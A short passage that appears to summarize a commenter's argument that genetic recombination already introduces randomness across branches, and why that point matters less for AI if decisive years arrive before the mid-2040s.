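The other comment points out that chance already affects how DNA recombines before conception, so different people are born in different branches. The commenter expected this to make societies diverge substantially within a few hundred years at most, which weakens the case for adding more randomness to protect against slow dangers. This argument is less relevant to AI, because if the decisive years come before the mid-2040s, almost everyone who will make the important decisions has already been born.
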